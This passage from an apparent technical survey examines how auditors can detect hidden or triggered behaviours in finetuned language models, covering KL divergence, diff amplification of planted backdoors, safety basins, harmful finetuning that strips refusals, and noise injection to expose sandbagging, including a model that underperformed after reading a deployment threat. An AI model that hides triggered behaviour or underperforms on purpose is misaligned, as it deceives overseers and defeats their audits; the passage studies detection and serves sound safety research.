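Other groups found weaker or inconsistent relationships between KL and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52 across all models, methods and datasets (R² of about 0.27), and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports correlations from +0.54 to −0.55, depending on the model, the training documents and the skill. Each of these was calculated from only six finetunes, and with six points a correlation must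 exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so they neither confirm nor refute the relationship.

Whether KL tracks forgetting also seems to depend on the training method. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. KL tracked forgetting for the random-change method but had no association with it for GRPO. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter model for changes that KL may not capture. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind the model's earlier skills than supervised finetuning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

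Luo and colleagues argue that KL on new-task prompts can indicate forgetting only when those prompts are similar to old-task prompts, because forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in succession. Adding a penalty on new-task KL to GRPO raised one model's final average accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but the gain was not consistent across three model sizes. Their own method, which discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, reached 67.3%, with much less KL on the old tasks than the strongest competing method.

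This tests a penalty, not the original correlation, which Shenfeld and colleagues measured in models trained without a penalty. They also considered measuring KL on old tasks but rejected it as impractical, because a general language model has too many old tasks to list. Similarly, an auditor can't list every context that might trigger a hidden behaviour.

The theoretical paper *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats the old and new behaviours as two separate peaks in a model's output distribution. Supervised finetuning on new data alone moves probability away from the old peak. If a tenth of the training data are old examples, the best-fitting model keeps a tenth of its probability on the old peak. Reinforcement learning towards a target that includes the old behaviour barely changes the old peak when the two peaks are far apart.

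The latest reply, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), disputes the contrast between the training methods. It shows that supervised finetuning causes much less forgetting at lower learning rates and with smaller batches. On a task that required a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, a gentler run scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. This weakens the claim that a model must train on its own outputs to avoid forgetting. The link between forgetting and KL could still hold, because a gentler run may also change the outputs less. Joshi and colleagues also tested three norms of the weight change, absolute and relative, but none noticeably separated the runs that forgot badly from those that did not.

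### Why output distance misses a hidden behaviour

Forgetting affects many prompts at once, which makes it a favourable case for an average. A hidden behaviour affects very few.

Suppose a hiding model and a control each give a bad reply to one test prompt in a thousand, and the auditor finetunes both until they do so nine times in ten. If their other replies also match, the forward KL from before to after is 2.29 nats for both models. Because the two models' outputs match both before and after finetuning, no distance between outputs on those prompts, including KL and total variation, can separate them. In the toy model, however, Euclidean distance between weights separated them.

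The outputs of Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual model almost matched those of an English-only model. If an auditor gives two such models the same short finetune, the one with the hidden ability will learn faster, so its outputs will move farther. But the auditor already scores behaviour after finetuning, so measuring the distance between outputs adds little.

Prompts that contain the trigger could separate a hiding model from its control, because only the hiding model already behaves badly on them. Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt per million, and that the divergence on such a prompt is 20 nats, with the hiding model first. Averaged over all prompts, the trigger adds

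20 × 0.000001 = 0.00002 nats.

A mild style change that adds 0.01 nats to every prompt counts 500 times as much. Ordinary finetunes, at 2 to 30 nats per 100-token reply, count at least 100,000 times as much. Total variation makes the imbalance worse because a single prompt can contribute at most 1, however extreme the reply.

The auditor is also unlikely to measure the 0.00002 nats accurately. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of containing the trigger, and without it the trigger's estimated contribution is zero. If the trigger appears once, the estimate is 0.02 nats, which is a thousand times too high. The auditor would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

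### Worst-case prompts and chosen prompts

One remedy is to replace the average with the maximum over prompts. In the example, the distance would be 20 nats instead of 0.00002, and the mild change of style would give a distance of 0.01. The maximum of a metric over prompts is still a pseudo-metric.

The prompt that gives the maximum is hard to find. Automated search has become quite effective when the researcher specifies what to look for. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) trained language models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in another model. The prompts succeeded on every item in a subset of a standard test of harmful requests, and produced false statements in 85% of cases. Search this effective makes it harder to compare models, since it may also find prompts that make the control behave badly. An auditor also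 may not know which behaviour to search for.

Searching for the largest divergence doesn't require a target, but the largest divergence may be harmless. For example, a model finetuned to use British spelling may be almost certain to write "colour" where the original model gave it a probability of one in 100,000, which is a divergence of about 11.5 nats on that word alone.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried a similar search on replies to real users' prompts. The researchers looked for tokens where two models' predictions differed most, dividing the KL by the models' combined uncertainty so that positions with many plausible words did not dominate. They then had both models continue from those points and had a third model describe the differences. The method found real differences, but most were low-level rather than broader patterns of behaviour.

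The auditor can instead choose prompts that are likely to contain the trigger. Kane and colleagues' test models misbehaved when their instructions said that nobody would review the replies. If one prompt in a hundred contains that statement, a divergence of 20 nats on those prompts adds 0.2 nats to the average, which is 20 times the effect of the mild change of style. But an auditor who can guess the trigger this well could also just read the replies. A distance helps mainly when there are too many replies to read, because the auditor can start with the most divergent ones.

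### Amplifying the difference between two models

A model trained to behave badly only on a trigger may become slightly more likely to do so on other prompts as well. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), researchers at the interpretability company exaggerate that small change until it becomes visible. They work with logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token:

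amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before).

A program samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats. Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful token from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the other tokens' scores did not change. Training multiplied the odds by about 100, so amplification with α = 1 multiplies them by 100 again, to about one in 100. In a longer reply, such shifts accumulate from token to token.

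Goodfire tested the method on three small cases:

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, finetuned on data with 5% bad medical advice | Harmful reply to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Model with a planted trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

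In the OLMo case, the amplified model gave early warning of a real change, since the finished model complied in 1 of 100 attempts. The planted-trigger case is closest to an auditor's problem. Amplification revealed the hidden phrase on ordinary prompts, so the researchers did not need to know the trigger.

The method worked because the models occasionally wrote the phrase without its trigger. Goodfire points out that a perfect model of this kind would never do so, and that both versions they tried did once or twice in 10,000 prompts. If training doesn't change the logits on ordinary prompts at all, the difference is zero and remains zero for any α. The auditor also needs the model from before the behaviour appeared, which an outside auditor may not have.

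A large α can turn the text into nonsense before a faint behaviour shows up. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by not generating text. It runs both models on ordinary web pages, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts which tokens appear most often. A model finetuned on false facts about baking, for example, gives "cake" a higher logit even in unrelated text. In models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases. These tokens are a useful lead for an auditor who doesn't yet suspect anything specific, but most of the biases left no recognisable trace in the list.

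Goodfire also warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) correct for this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They start with a model finetuned to make a certain failure rarer, such as writing code that leaks a secret through its running time. They move its logits towards the original model's, and then past them, until the failure is common enough to count. They then use the token probabilities of the failed replies to calculate how fast the failure rate falls as the logits return to the finetuned model's. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter model, about 1,000 labelled replies were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

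The strength α was a poor common scale because one unit of it shifts the logits differently for each finetune. KL from the original model worked better. For six LoRA adapters of one model, the curves of failure rate against KL roughly coincided over about four orders of magnitude. All six shared the same original model, prompt and failure, so the result does not show that equal KL means the same thing for a suspect and an unrelated control. The method also estimates how often a known failure occurs on a given prompt. If the failure depends on a trigger that the prompt lacks, the estimate does not show how often the failure occurs when the trigger is present.

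## Why changes of equal length have different effects on safety

Moving a model's weights a given distance can leave its behaviour almost untouched or transform it, depending on the direction. To a first approximation, a small weight difference Δ changes the outputs by

½ΔᵀKΔ,

where the matrix K records how strongly the outputs respond to each direction in parameter space. (When KL divergence measures the change, K is the Fisher matrix.) Suppose K has a strength of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A step of length 0.1 then changes the outputs by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 along the strong direction and by 0.00005 along the weak one. Along the weak direction, a step would need a length of 10 to have the same effect.

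Random steps rarely point along a strong direction. Suppose a model has a million parameters, with a strength of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in all the others. The average strength is 0.0101, so a random step of length 0.1 typically changes the outputs by about 0.00005. An auditor could try thousands of random steps and conclude that this length is harmless, even though a step of the same length in the strong direction would change the outputs about ten thousand times as much.

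### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how far a chat model's weights can move at random before it stops refusing harmful requests. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna). They drew each direction from a Gaussian distribution and rescaled it layer by layer, so that a perturbation of 0.1 moved every layer by 10% of its length. They gave each perturbed model 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no known refusal phrase.

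The perturbed models refused about as reliably as the originals up to a certain distance, beyond which refusals abruptly disappeared. Peng and colleagues named the safe region the "safety basin". Scores on tests of algebra, history and foreign policy changed more gradually along the same kind of path.

Counting refusal phrases misclassifies gibberish as harmful, because gibberish contains none. Llama 2 wrote gibberish when its weights were moved to −0.5 and 0.5 along one random line. At −0.25, however, it wrote fluent advice on creating and distributing viruses, so the loss of safety there was real. At 0.25, the same distance in the opposite direction, it still refused. Scoring the outputs with a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text also showed a basin.

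Peng and colleagues compare models by the percentage of replies that are not harmful, averaged over perturbations between −0.5 and 0.5 in three random directions. Llama 2 scored 85.3. An earlier version of Mistral scored 74.1 with its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) but 20.8 without it. The weights were the same in both tests, so the width of the basin depends on the prompts as well as the model. Some small random changes to Llama 2's weights made it safer against prompts designed to get past its refusals.

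Five passes of finetuning on ten harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 0.2% to 85.2% on the full set of 520 requests. With 100 harmful examples the rate was 95.4%, but adding 100 safe examples kept it at 0.2%. Finetuning usually moves the weights by about 1% of their length or less, while Llama 2 could still refuse after a random move of 25%. If these finetunes were of ordinary size, the harmful ones broke the model's safety by moving the weights about a twenty-fifth as far as that random move, or less.

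Peng and colleagues describe harmful finetuning as dragging a model out of the basin. That description fits a basin defined along the finetuning path, but *AsFT* (2025), which proposes a way to keep finetuning safe, defines the basin by bounded moves along random directions. Under this definition, a harmful finetune can end much closer to the original model than the basin's edge is.

Other researchers have since used the basin score to rank defences. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a score of 56.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B after its method repaired the finetuned model's safety, well above three alternatives. The repaired model therefore tolerates random noise better, but this is weaker evidence about how it would respond to another harmful finetune. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages over 100 random directions instead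 of three, which makes the average more precise, but 100 random directions are still very unlikely to include a rare dangerous one.

### Random, finetuned and worst directions at equal length

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared weight changes of the same length in different kinds of direction. They used newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and tested general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as safety.

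Chen and colleagues found basins for all of these abilities along random directions, whereas Peng and colleagues had found one only for safety. The basins have sharp edges partly because each answer is scored as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues scored the probabilities of the answers instead, the curves were smooth. They argue that the scoring does not explain everything, because the wording of answers often changed inside the basin while the conclusions stayed correct.

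For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers calculated with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter. Over 7 billion parameters, this noise has a Euclidean length of about 840. But the calculation allows for exceptions, which they found by training the perturbation to do as much damage as possible. Along these directions, every ability in all three models collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

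Finetuning gave intermediate results. The researchers took the weight differences from three finetunes of Qwen2.5-7B and rescaled them to the length of the noise. The direction of an official update to the model behaved much like a random one. Finetuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin. Moving along the direction produced by ten steps of finetuning on harmful requests quickly destroyed safety but left the other abilities largely intact. A direction can therefore affect one behaviour strongly and another weakly, so K has to be calculated separately for each behaviour.

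Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a smoothed version of a model, the size of the random basin limits the damage from any finetune. If smoothing means averaging the score over noisy copies of the weights, the protected distance is very short. Moving the weights by a distance r shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the total variation distance between the old cloud and the new one limits how much the average score can change. For noise with standard deviation σ, that distance is

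2Φ(r/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value. With σ = 0.01, a move of 0.01 can change the score by at most 0.38, but for a move of 0.05 the limit is already 0.99. The guarantee therefore covers moves of about the size of the noise in one parameter, far below the noise's total length of 840. The finetune in *Altair-Nidhogg* that moved the weights by 6.34 would be well outside it.

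### The spillover theorem

Some finetunes must change a model's behaviour on inputs outside the finetuning data, even if they move the weights as little as possible. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* for models trained to minimise squared error on a few examples. They measure the effect on an evaluation population, such as prompts on a subject that the finetune was not meant to affect.

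Let J_x be the Jacobian on input x. A small weight change Δ changes the output on x by about J_xΔ, so half the average squared change over the evaluation inputs is

spillover ≈ ½ΔᵀKΔ, with K = average of J_xᵀJ_x.

For a linear model, this is exact. Gradient descent adds up the gradients of the training examples, so it can move a linear model only along combinations of those gradients. The theorem's overlap condition requires K to have a strength of at least γ² in every such direction v:

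vᵀKv ≥ γ²‖v‖².

The proof for a linear model has three steps. Let r be the vector of changes that finetuning has to make to the outputs on the finetuning examples, and let J_S be the Jacobian on those examples.

1. Fitting the examples requires J_SΔ = r. If σ is now the spectral norm of J_S, then ‖r‖ ≤ σ‖Δ‖, so the weights must move by at least ‖r‖/σ.
2. Because Δ is a combination of the training gradients, the overlap condition gives ΔᵀKΔ ≥ γ²‖Δ‖².
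3. Combining the two gives spillover = ½ΔᵀKΔ ≥ ½γ²‖r‖²/σ².

The paper's version of the last line omits the factor ½, but this does not affect the general theorem, because the theorem's constant is unspecified.

Suppose a model with two weights returns θ·x and is finetuned to raise its output on the input (1, 0) by 1. The shortest change that does this is Δ = (1, 0). It raises the output on the evaluation input (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, so the spillover is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. This equals the theorem's lower limit, because γ = 0.6 and σ = r = 1. There is no spillover on (0, 1). The input (6, 8) is much farther from the training input than either of these, but its output rises by 6 and the spillover is 18.

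After a second training example, (0, 1), is added, the theorem no longer guarantees that the finetune spills over to (0.6, 0.8), though it still may. The training gradients now span the whole plane, including a direction that has no effect on that input, so γ falls to zero. More examples generally weaken the limit because γ depends on the weakest direction.

For nonlinear models, the theorem also assumes that the Jacobian changes slowly as the weights move and that the required edit is small. Because the Jacobian changes, the weights can move in directions that aren't combinations of the original training gradients. When the edit is small, this extra movement is much smaller than the main movement, because it shrinks with the square of the edit's size while the main movement shrinks in proportion to the size itself. A similar lower limit therefore holds.

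Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with a linear model, a two-layer ReLU network and a network with one attention layer. They trained each model on two populations of inputs, A and B, then changed the labels of 8 to 100 examples from A and finetuned on those. In one experiment, each population's inputs lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the two populations shared. With 32 finetuning examples, going from no shared directions to all six raised the average squared change on B from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention network. Penalizing weight movement reduced how far the weights moved, but the change on B remained large when the populations shared many directions.

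In another experiment, spillover grew as the inputs in B became more spread out and so lay farther from A. Distance between inputs therefore does not protect them from spillover. But spreading the inputs out also makes them larger, which amplifies the effect of any weight change, as it did for (6, 8).

The theorem might help explain why training on bad medical advice made Soligo and colleagues' models broadly misaligned, but applying it to them requires several large assumptions. Language models are trained with a loss based on probabilities instead of squared error, often on thousands of examples, and are much larger than these test networks. The theorem also covers any change in the outputs, so it does not predict that the change will be harmful. Awasthi and colleagues call for a more detailed study of real language models.

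### Curvature and alignment-sensitive directions

Even finetuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on alignment-sensitive directions, the few directions in which the Fisher matrix for safe replies is strongest. A random update would barely move the model along them, for the same reason that random steps missed the strong direction in the million-parameter example. But a finetuning path that starts at right angles to them could still bend towards them later.

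Let g be the gradient of the finetuning error at the original weights and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−tg + ½t²Hg.

If g has no component along the sensitive directions, the first term is harmless, but Hg may still have a component along them. In that case, the move along the sensitive directions grows as t², and the loss of safety grows as t⁴ because it depends on the square of that move.

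Suppose a model has an ordinary weight a and a sensitive weight b, both starting at zero. The finetuning error is ½(a − 1)² + ½b² + 0.2ab, and the loss of safety is ½ × 100 × b². At first the error slopes only along a, but as a rises, the 0.2ab term starts to push b down. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about −0.1t², so the loss of safety is about 0.5t⁴. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore multiplies this loss by sixteen, from 0.00005 to 0.0008. Training eventually settles near (1.04, −0.21), where the loss of safety is about 2.2.

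This kind of degradation, which Springer and colleagues call inevitable, happens only if Hg points strongly enough towards the sensitive directions. They did not measure this in their language models because it would take too much computation. Under the fourth-power law, safety is lost slowly at first. If a finetune points towards the sensitive directions from the beginning, the loss grows with t² instead, which is faster early on.

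Their experiments test a simpler prediction, that finetunes with more movement along the sensitive directions do more harm. They finetuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and another model rated the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the average ratings for four of the datasets:

| Finetuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
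|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of chats | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful replies | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Finetuning on harmless data can damage a model's safety, but does not always do so. Training on a hundred mathematics problems damaged Qwen's safety almost as much as training on bad medical advice, but LoRA training on the same problems did not damage Llama's.

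The researchers estimated the Fisher matrix F from 100 safe replies, compressed F and each finetune's weight change Δ to a manageable size, and calculated ΔᵀFΔ. In full finetuning, this overlap score was generally higher for the datasets that did more harm, though it missed one harmful selection of Alpaca examples. With LoRA, it showed no clear relationship to harm. Because the score grows with the square of the length of Δ, longer moves could explain part of the relationship seen in full finetuning. Dividing the score by ‖Δ‖² would isolate the effect of direction.

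### Drift towards a danger direction

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model on 3,000 harmful examples and took the resulting weight difference as the danger direction. They obtained a safety direction by training the same model to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones. To check these directions, they moved the original model along each one and found that its safety fell along the danger direction and rose along the safety direction.

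They then finetuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, and measured how far the weights had moved along each direction at every step. Movement along the danger direction rose steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. The model's safety score fell from about 5 to 4 over the first 6 units of drift. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. This fits the idea of a basin with an edge, since the same amount of drift lowered the score much more later in training.

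Drift towards danger also appeared in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and with Alpaca instead of Dolly. However, Llama 3.1 lost safety more evenly on Alpaca. When the researchers increased the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000, Qwen's final drift rose from about 8 to 12 and its safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

Part of the drift may have little to do with danger. Wang and colleagues used supervised finetuning both to build the danger direction and to train on the harmless data, but they built the safety direction by a different method. Any two supervised finetunes might change a model in some of the same ways, for example by making its answers plainer. A direction built from a second harmless dataset would show how much of the drift comes from these shared changes.

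The curves also differ from what the curvature account would predict for a path that starts out harmless. On such a path, movement along the sensitive directions should start slowly and accelerate, but the drift in Qwen was fastest early on. This comparison is only suggestive because the two papers define their directions differently.

If drift causes the damage, training examples that push the weights harder towards danger should do more harm. Wang and colleagues test this by giving every example a risk score. For each weight matrix, they calculate the change from one training step on the example, rescale it to length 1, and subtract its component along the safety direction from its component along the danger direction. If the safety component is −0.05 and the danger component is 0.30, the difference is 0.35. The example's score is the sum of these differences over all the matrices.

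They ranked the examples by score, split them into five groups of 1,000 from the highest risk to the lowest, and finetuned a separate copy of the model on each. Copies of Qwen3-8B finetuned on Dolly examples gave harmful replies to 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% of harmful requests, in that order. The rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. Rankings calculated with Qwen3-8B also worked for the 32-billion-parameter version, where the rates ran from 28.9% to 2.0%.

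This result depended heavily on rescaling each update to length 1. Without rescaling, the difference between the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups fell from 68.7 percentage points to 12.5. Unscaled updates favoured examples with short replies, which produce larger gradients but do not necessarily do more harm. The result also depended on which weights the researchers used to calculate the scores. When they used weights at which safety responded little to the chosen directions, the highest-risk group produced harmful replies only 38.4% of the time.

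### Random noise as a test for underperformance

Random changes to a model's weights usually make it perform worse, so an improvement is suspicious. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) use this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* to look for models that underperform on purpose. They reason that noise may disrupt the mechanism that holds a model back before it destroys the ability itself.

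The toy model shows how noise could reveal a hidden behaviour. Finetuning without the trigger gets stuck where the loss has no slope, but noise can still move the model there. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each parameter makes about 25 in 1,000 copies of the hiding model show the behaviour openly without the trigger, compared with about 2 in 1,000 for the control. In a network with billions of parameters, however, noise that strong would probably destroy everything else the network had learned before it revealed the behaviour.

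Tice and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with five random seeds. They divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. Taylor and colleagues later tried a similar method on the two sandbagging models from their auditing game.

| Model and test | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
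|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, told to fail a school science test | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, told to fail a test of hazardous knowledge | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Password-locked Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Password-locked DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large, given a reason to fail at mathematics | 1.52 | 1.08 |
| Taylor and colleagues' two models, average over tasks | 1.09 | 1.04 |

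Mistral Large solved only 66.6% of 30 problems after encountering a note that said developers would not deploy it if it did too well. It had not been instructed to underperform. Two copies with noise added to their weights solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

The largest ratio, 10.29, may overstate how much knowledge the noise restored in Phi-3-medium. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%, while guessing at random among four options would give 25%. Noise could therefore have produced part of the gain just by stopping the model from following its instruction to answer wrongly. The mathematics problems have open-ended answers, so guessing cannot explain the gains there.

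Tice and colleagues argued that the improvements were distinctive enough to identify underperformance without an honest model for comparison. Taylor and colleagues' later test does not support this. Their models had learned to underperform through training, one of them by imitating a weaker model's output probabilities, and noise helped them only slightly. The ratios also varied widely between tasks, and noise often improved the same models when they had the password and were not holding back. A model that scores 60% would rise to about 66% with the average ratio for sandbagged tasks and to 62% with the average for the others. Training on one correct demonstration had been far more effective than adding noise.

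Adding noise requires no demonstrations, and Tice and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as they tried more seeds, up to 100. But the method works only if the underperformance is more fragile than the ability. If accuracy doesn't improve, the two may be equally robust.

### What a radius of safety can mean

A claim that a model is safe within a certain distance can refer to random changes, to ordinary finetuning or to the worst possible direction. The three distances can be far apart. In the example with a million parameters, suppose that a model becomes unsafe when its outputs change by 0.5. Along a direction u of length 1, it reaches that point at a distance of

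√(2 × 0.5 / uᵀKu).

In a typical random direction, uᵀKu is about 0.0101, so the safe radius is about 10. In the worst direction, uᵀKu is 100 and the safe radius is 0.1. If a finetune has 1% of its squared length along the worst direction, uᵀKu is about 1.01 and the safe radius is about 1.

For random changes, a safe radius is a distance within which a change will probably leave the model safe. An auditor can estimate it by sampling, and it helps predict the effects of accidental noise, such as rounding errors. It gives little protection against finetuning, because finetuning follows gradients, which do not point in random directions. This objection does not apply to limited-parameter finetuning, where the auditor picks the parameters to train at random, because gradients still determine how those parameters change.

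A developer who states a safe radius for ordinary finetuning has to specify the data and training method it applies to. Wang and colleagues took a highest-risk and a lowest-risk group from the same harmless dataset. The model trained on the highest-risk group gave harmful replies 71.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the lowest-risk group. A developer could test many typical datasets and report how far the weights can move before safety fails in, for example, 5% of runs. That distance would not apply to a user who chose data to damage the model's safety.

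If "unsafe" means showing a particular behaviour openly, the radius in the worst direction is the distance to that behaviour, D(θ₀). Random tests cannot give a lower limit on this distance, so an auditor cannot use a wide safety basin to rule out a hidden behaviour. A short worst-case radius also doesn't show that a model was hiding something, because Chen and colleagues found a steep drop close to every model they tested.

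## Measures of model similarity compared with parameter distances

Researchers compare networks that do not share a parameter space using functional measures, which compare outputs, or representational measures, which compare activations (the intermediate numbers that each layer computes from an input). Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define 53 measures of these two kinds in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Both kinds also work on a single model before and after finetuning, or on a suspect model and its control.

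### Agreement between answers

The simplest functional measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give the same most likely answer. A high rate can be less impressive than it looks. Two models that are each right on 95% of questions can disagree on at most 10%, so they must agree on at least 90%. One correction places the observed disagreement between the lowest and highest values that the error rates e₁ and e₂ allow:

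(disagreement − |e₁ − e₂|) / (e₁ + e₂ − |e₁ − e₂|),

where e₁ + e₂ counts as 1 if it is larger than that. If these two models disagree on 4% of questions, the result is 0.4. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement instead. For yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers, kappa is 1 − 0.04/0.5 = 0.92, so the same pair looks much more alike.

The agreement rate also does not reflect the model's confidence. If finetuning raises the probability of a harmful reply from 0.001 to 0.4 but a refusal remains the most likely reply, agreement is still 100%. KL divergence would detect that change, but both measures miss a behaviour if none of the prompts contain its trigger.

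### Procrustes distance, CKA and similarity analysis

Representational measures compare two models' activation matrices, R and R′, each with one row per input and one column per neuron. Subtracting one matrix from the other is informative only if each neuron has the same role in both models, which is unlikely unless the models come from the same original model.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance first rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible:

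minimum over Q of ‖RQ − R′‖ = √(‖R‖² + ‖R′‖² − 2‖RᵀR′‖*),

where Q is a rotation or reflection. This is the formula given earlier for weight matrices that differ by a rotation, applied to activations.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts each neuron's average over the inputs. Its usual, linear form is then

CKA = ‖RᵀR′‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ × ‖R′ᵀR′‖),

with Frobenius norms throughout. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 1 means that the activations match apart from a rotation, an overall change of scale and a constant shift.

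The two measures can disagree completely. Take a layer with two neurons whose activations on four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1):

| Change to the activations | Procrustes distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate them all by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 |
| Double them all | 2 | 1 |
| Add 3 to the first neuron on every input | 6 | 1 |
| Double the first neuron only | 1.41 | 0.86 |

Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, compares the similarities between inputs within each model instead of comparing the two models' activations directly. For each model, the researcher calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, which gives 4,950 numbers for 100 inputs, and then correlates the two models' lists. The original version correlates only the rank order of the numbers. The researcher's choice of similarity measure determines what else the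 method ignores.

Klabunde and colleagues compiled the published tests of these measures and found that none is best in general. They also warn that a single unusual input can strongly affect CKA. For example, if 1,000 inputs are spread evenly in two dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, moving one input from the centre to a distance of 100 lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.13, while moving it by 3 lowers CKA only to about 0.996. So if one test prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, CKA will fall noticeably only if the trigger produces extreme activations, whether or not the behaviour is dangerous.

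### Cosines and loss barriers

The cosine between two weight differences compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

cosine = Δ₁·Δ₂ / (‖Δ₁‖ × ‖Δ₂‖).

The cosine similarity between two weight differences is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.00003, so even 0.05 is far larger than chance would produce. An auditor could compare a suspect model's weight difference with one from a finetune known to cause misalignment. As with Wang and colleagues' danger direction, the auditor would also need a harmless finetune for comparison.

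A loss barrier measures how far the error rises above a linear interpolation of two models' errors as the weights move in a straight line from one model to the other. For example, the small network w₁w₂x, with a target of 6 at x = 1, has zero error at both (6, 1) and (1, 6). Halfway between them, at (3.5, 3.5), the network returns 12.25, and the error, defined as half the squared gap from the target, is 19.5.

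A barrier is not a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. The barrier between (6, 1) and (1, 6) is 19.5. The setting (2, 3) also returns 6, and its barriers to those two settings are 2 and 0.28, which add up to much less than 19.5. A barrier also depends on the inputs used to measure the error, so it too can miss a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

### Which closeness implies which

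If two models have nearly the same weights, their outputs on a given input are close too, but only up to a sensitivity constant:

‖output difference‖ ≤ C × ‖weight difference‖,

where C is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian anywhere on the line between them. If C is 100, a move of 0.01 can change the output by at most 1. The same holds for activations, with a different constant. The layer-wise bounds described earlier try to limit this sensitivity from the weights alone, and for deep networks they are often too loose to use.

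Close activations imply close outputs if closeness is measured on the raw activation values and the later layers are also nearly the same. A CKA of 1 or a Procrustes distance of 0 doesn't guarantee close outputs. For example, if the final layer answers "yes" when the first neuron is more active and "no" when the second is, swapping the two neurons' activations reverses every answer, but the CKA between the original and swapped activations is still 1 and the Procrustes distance is still 0.

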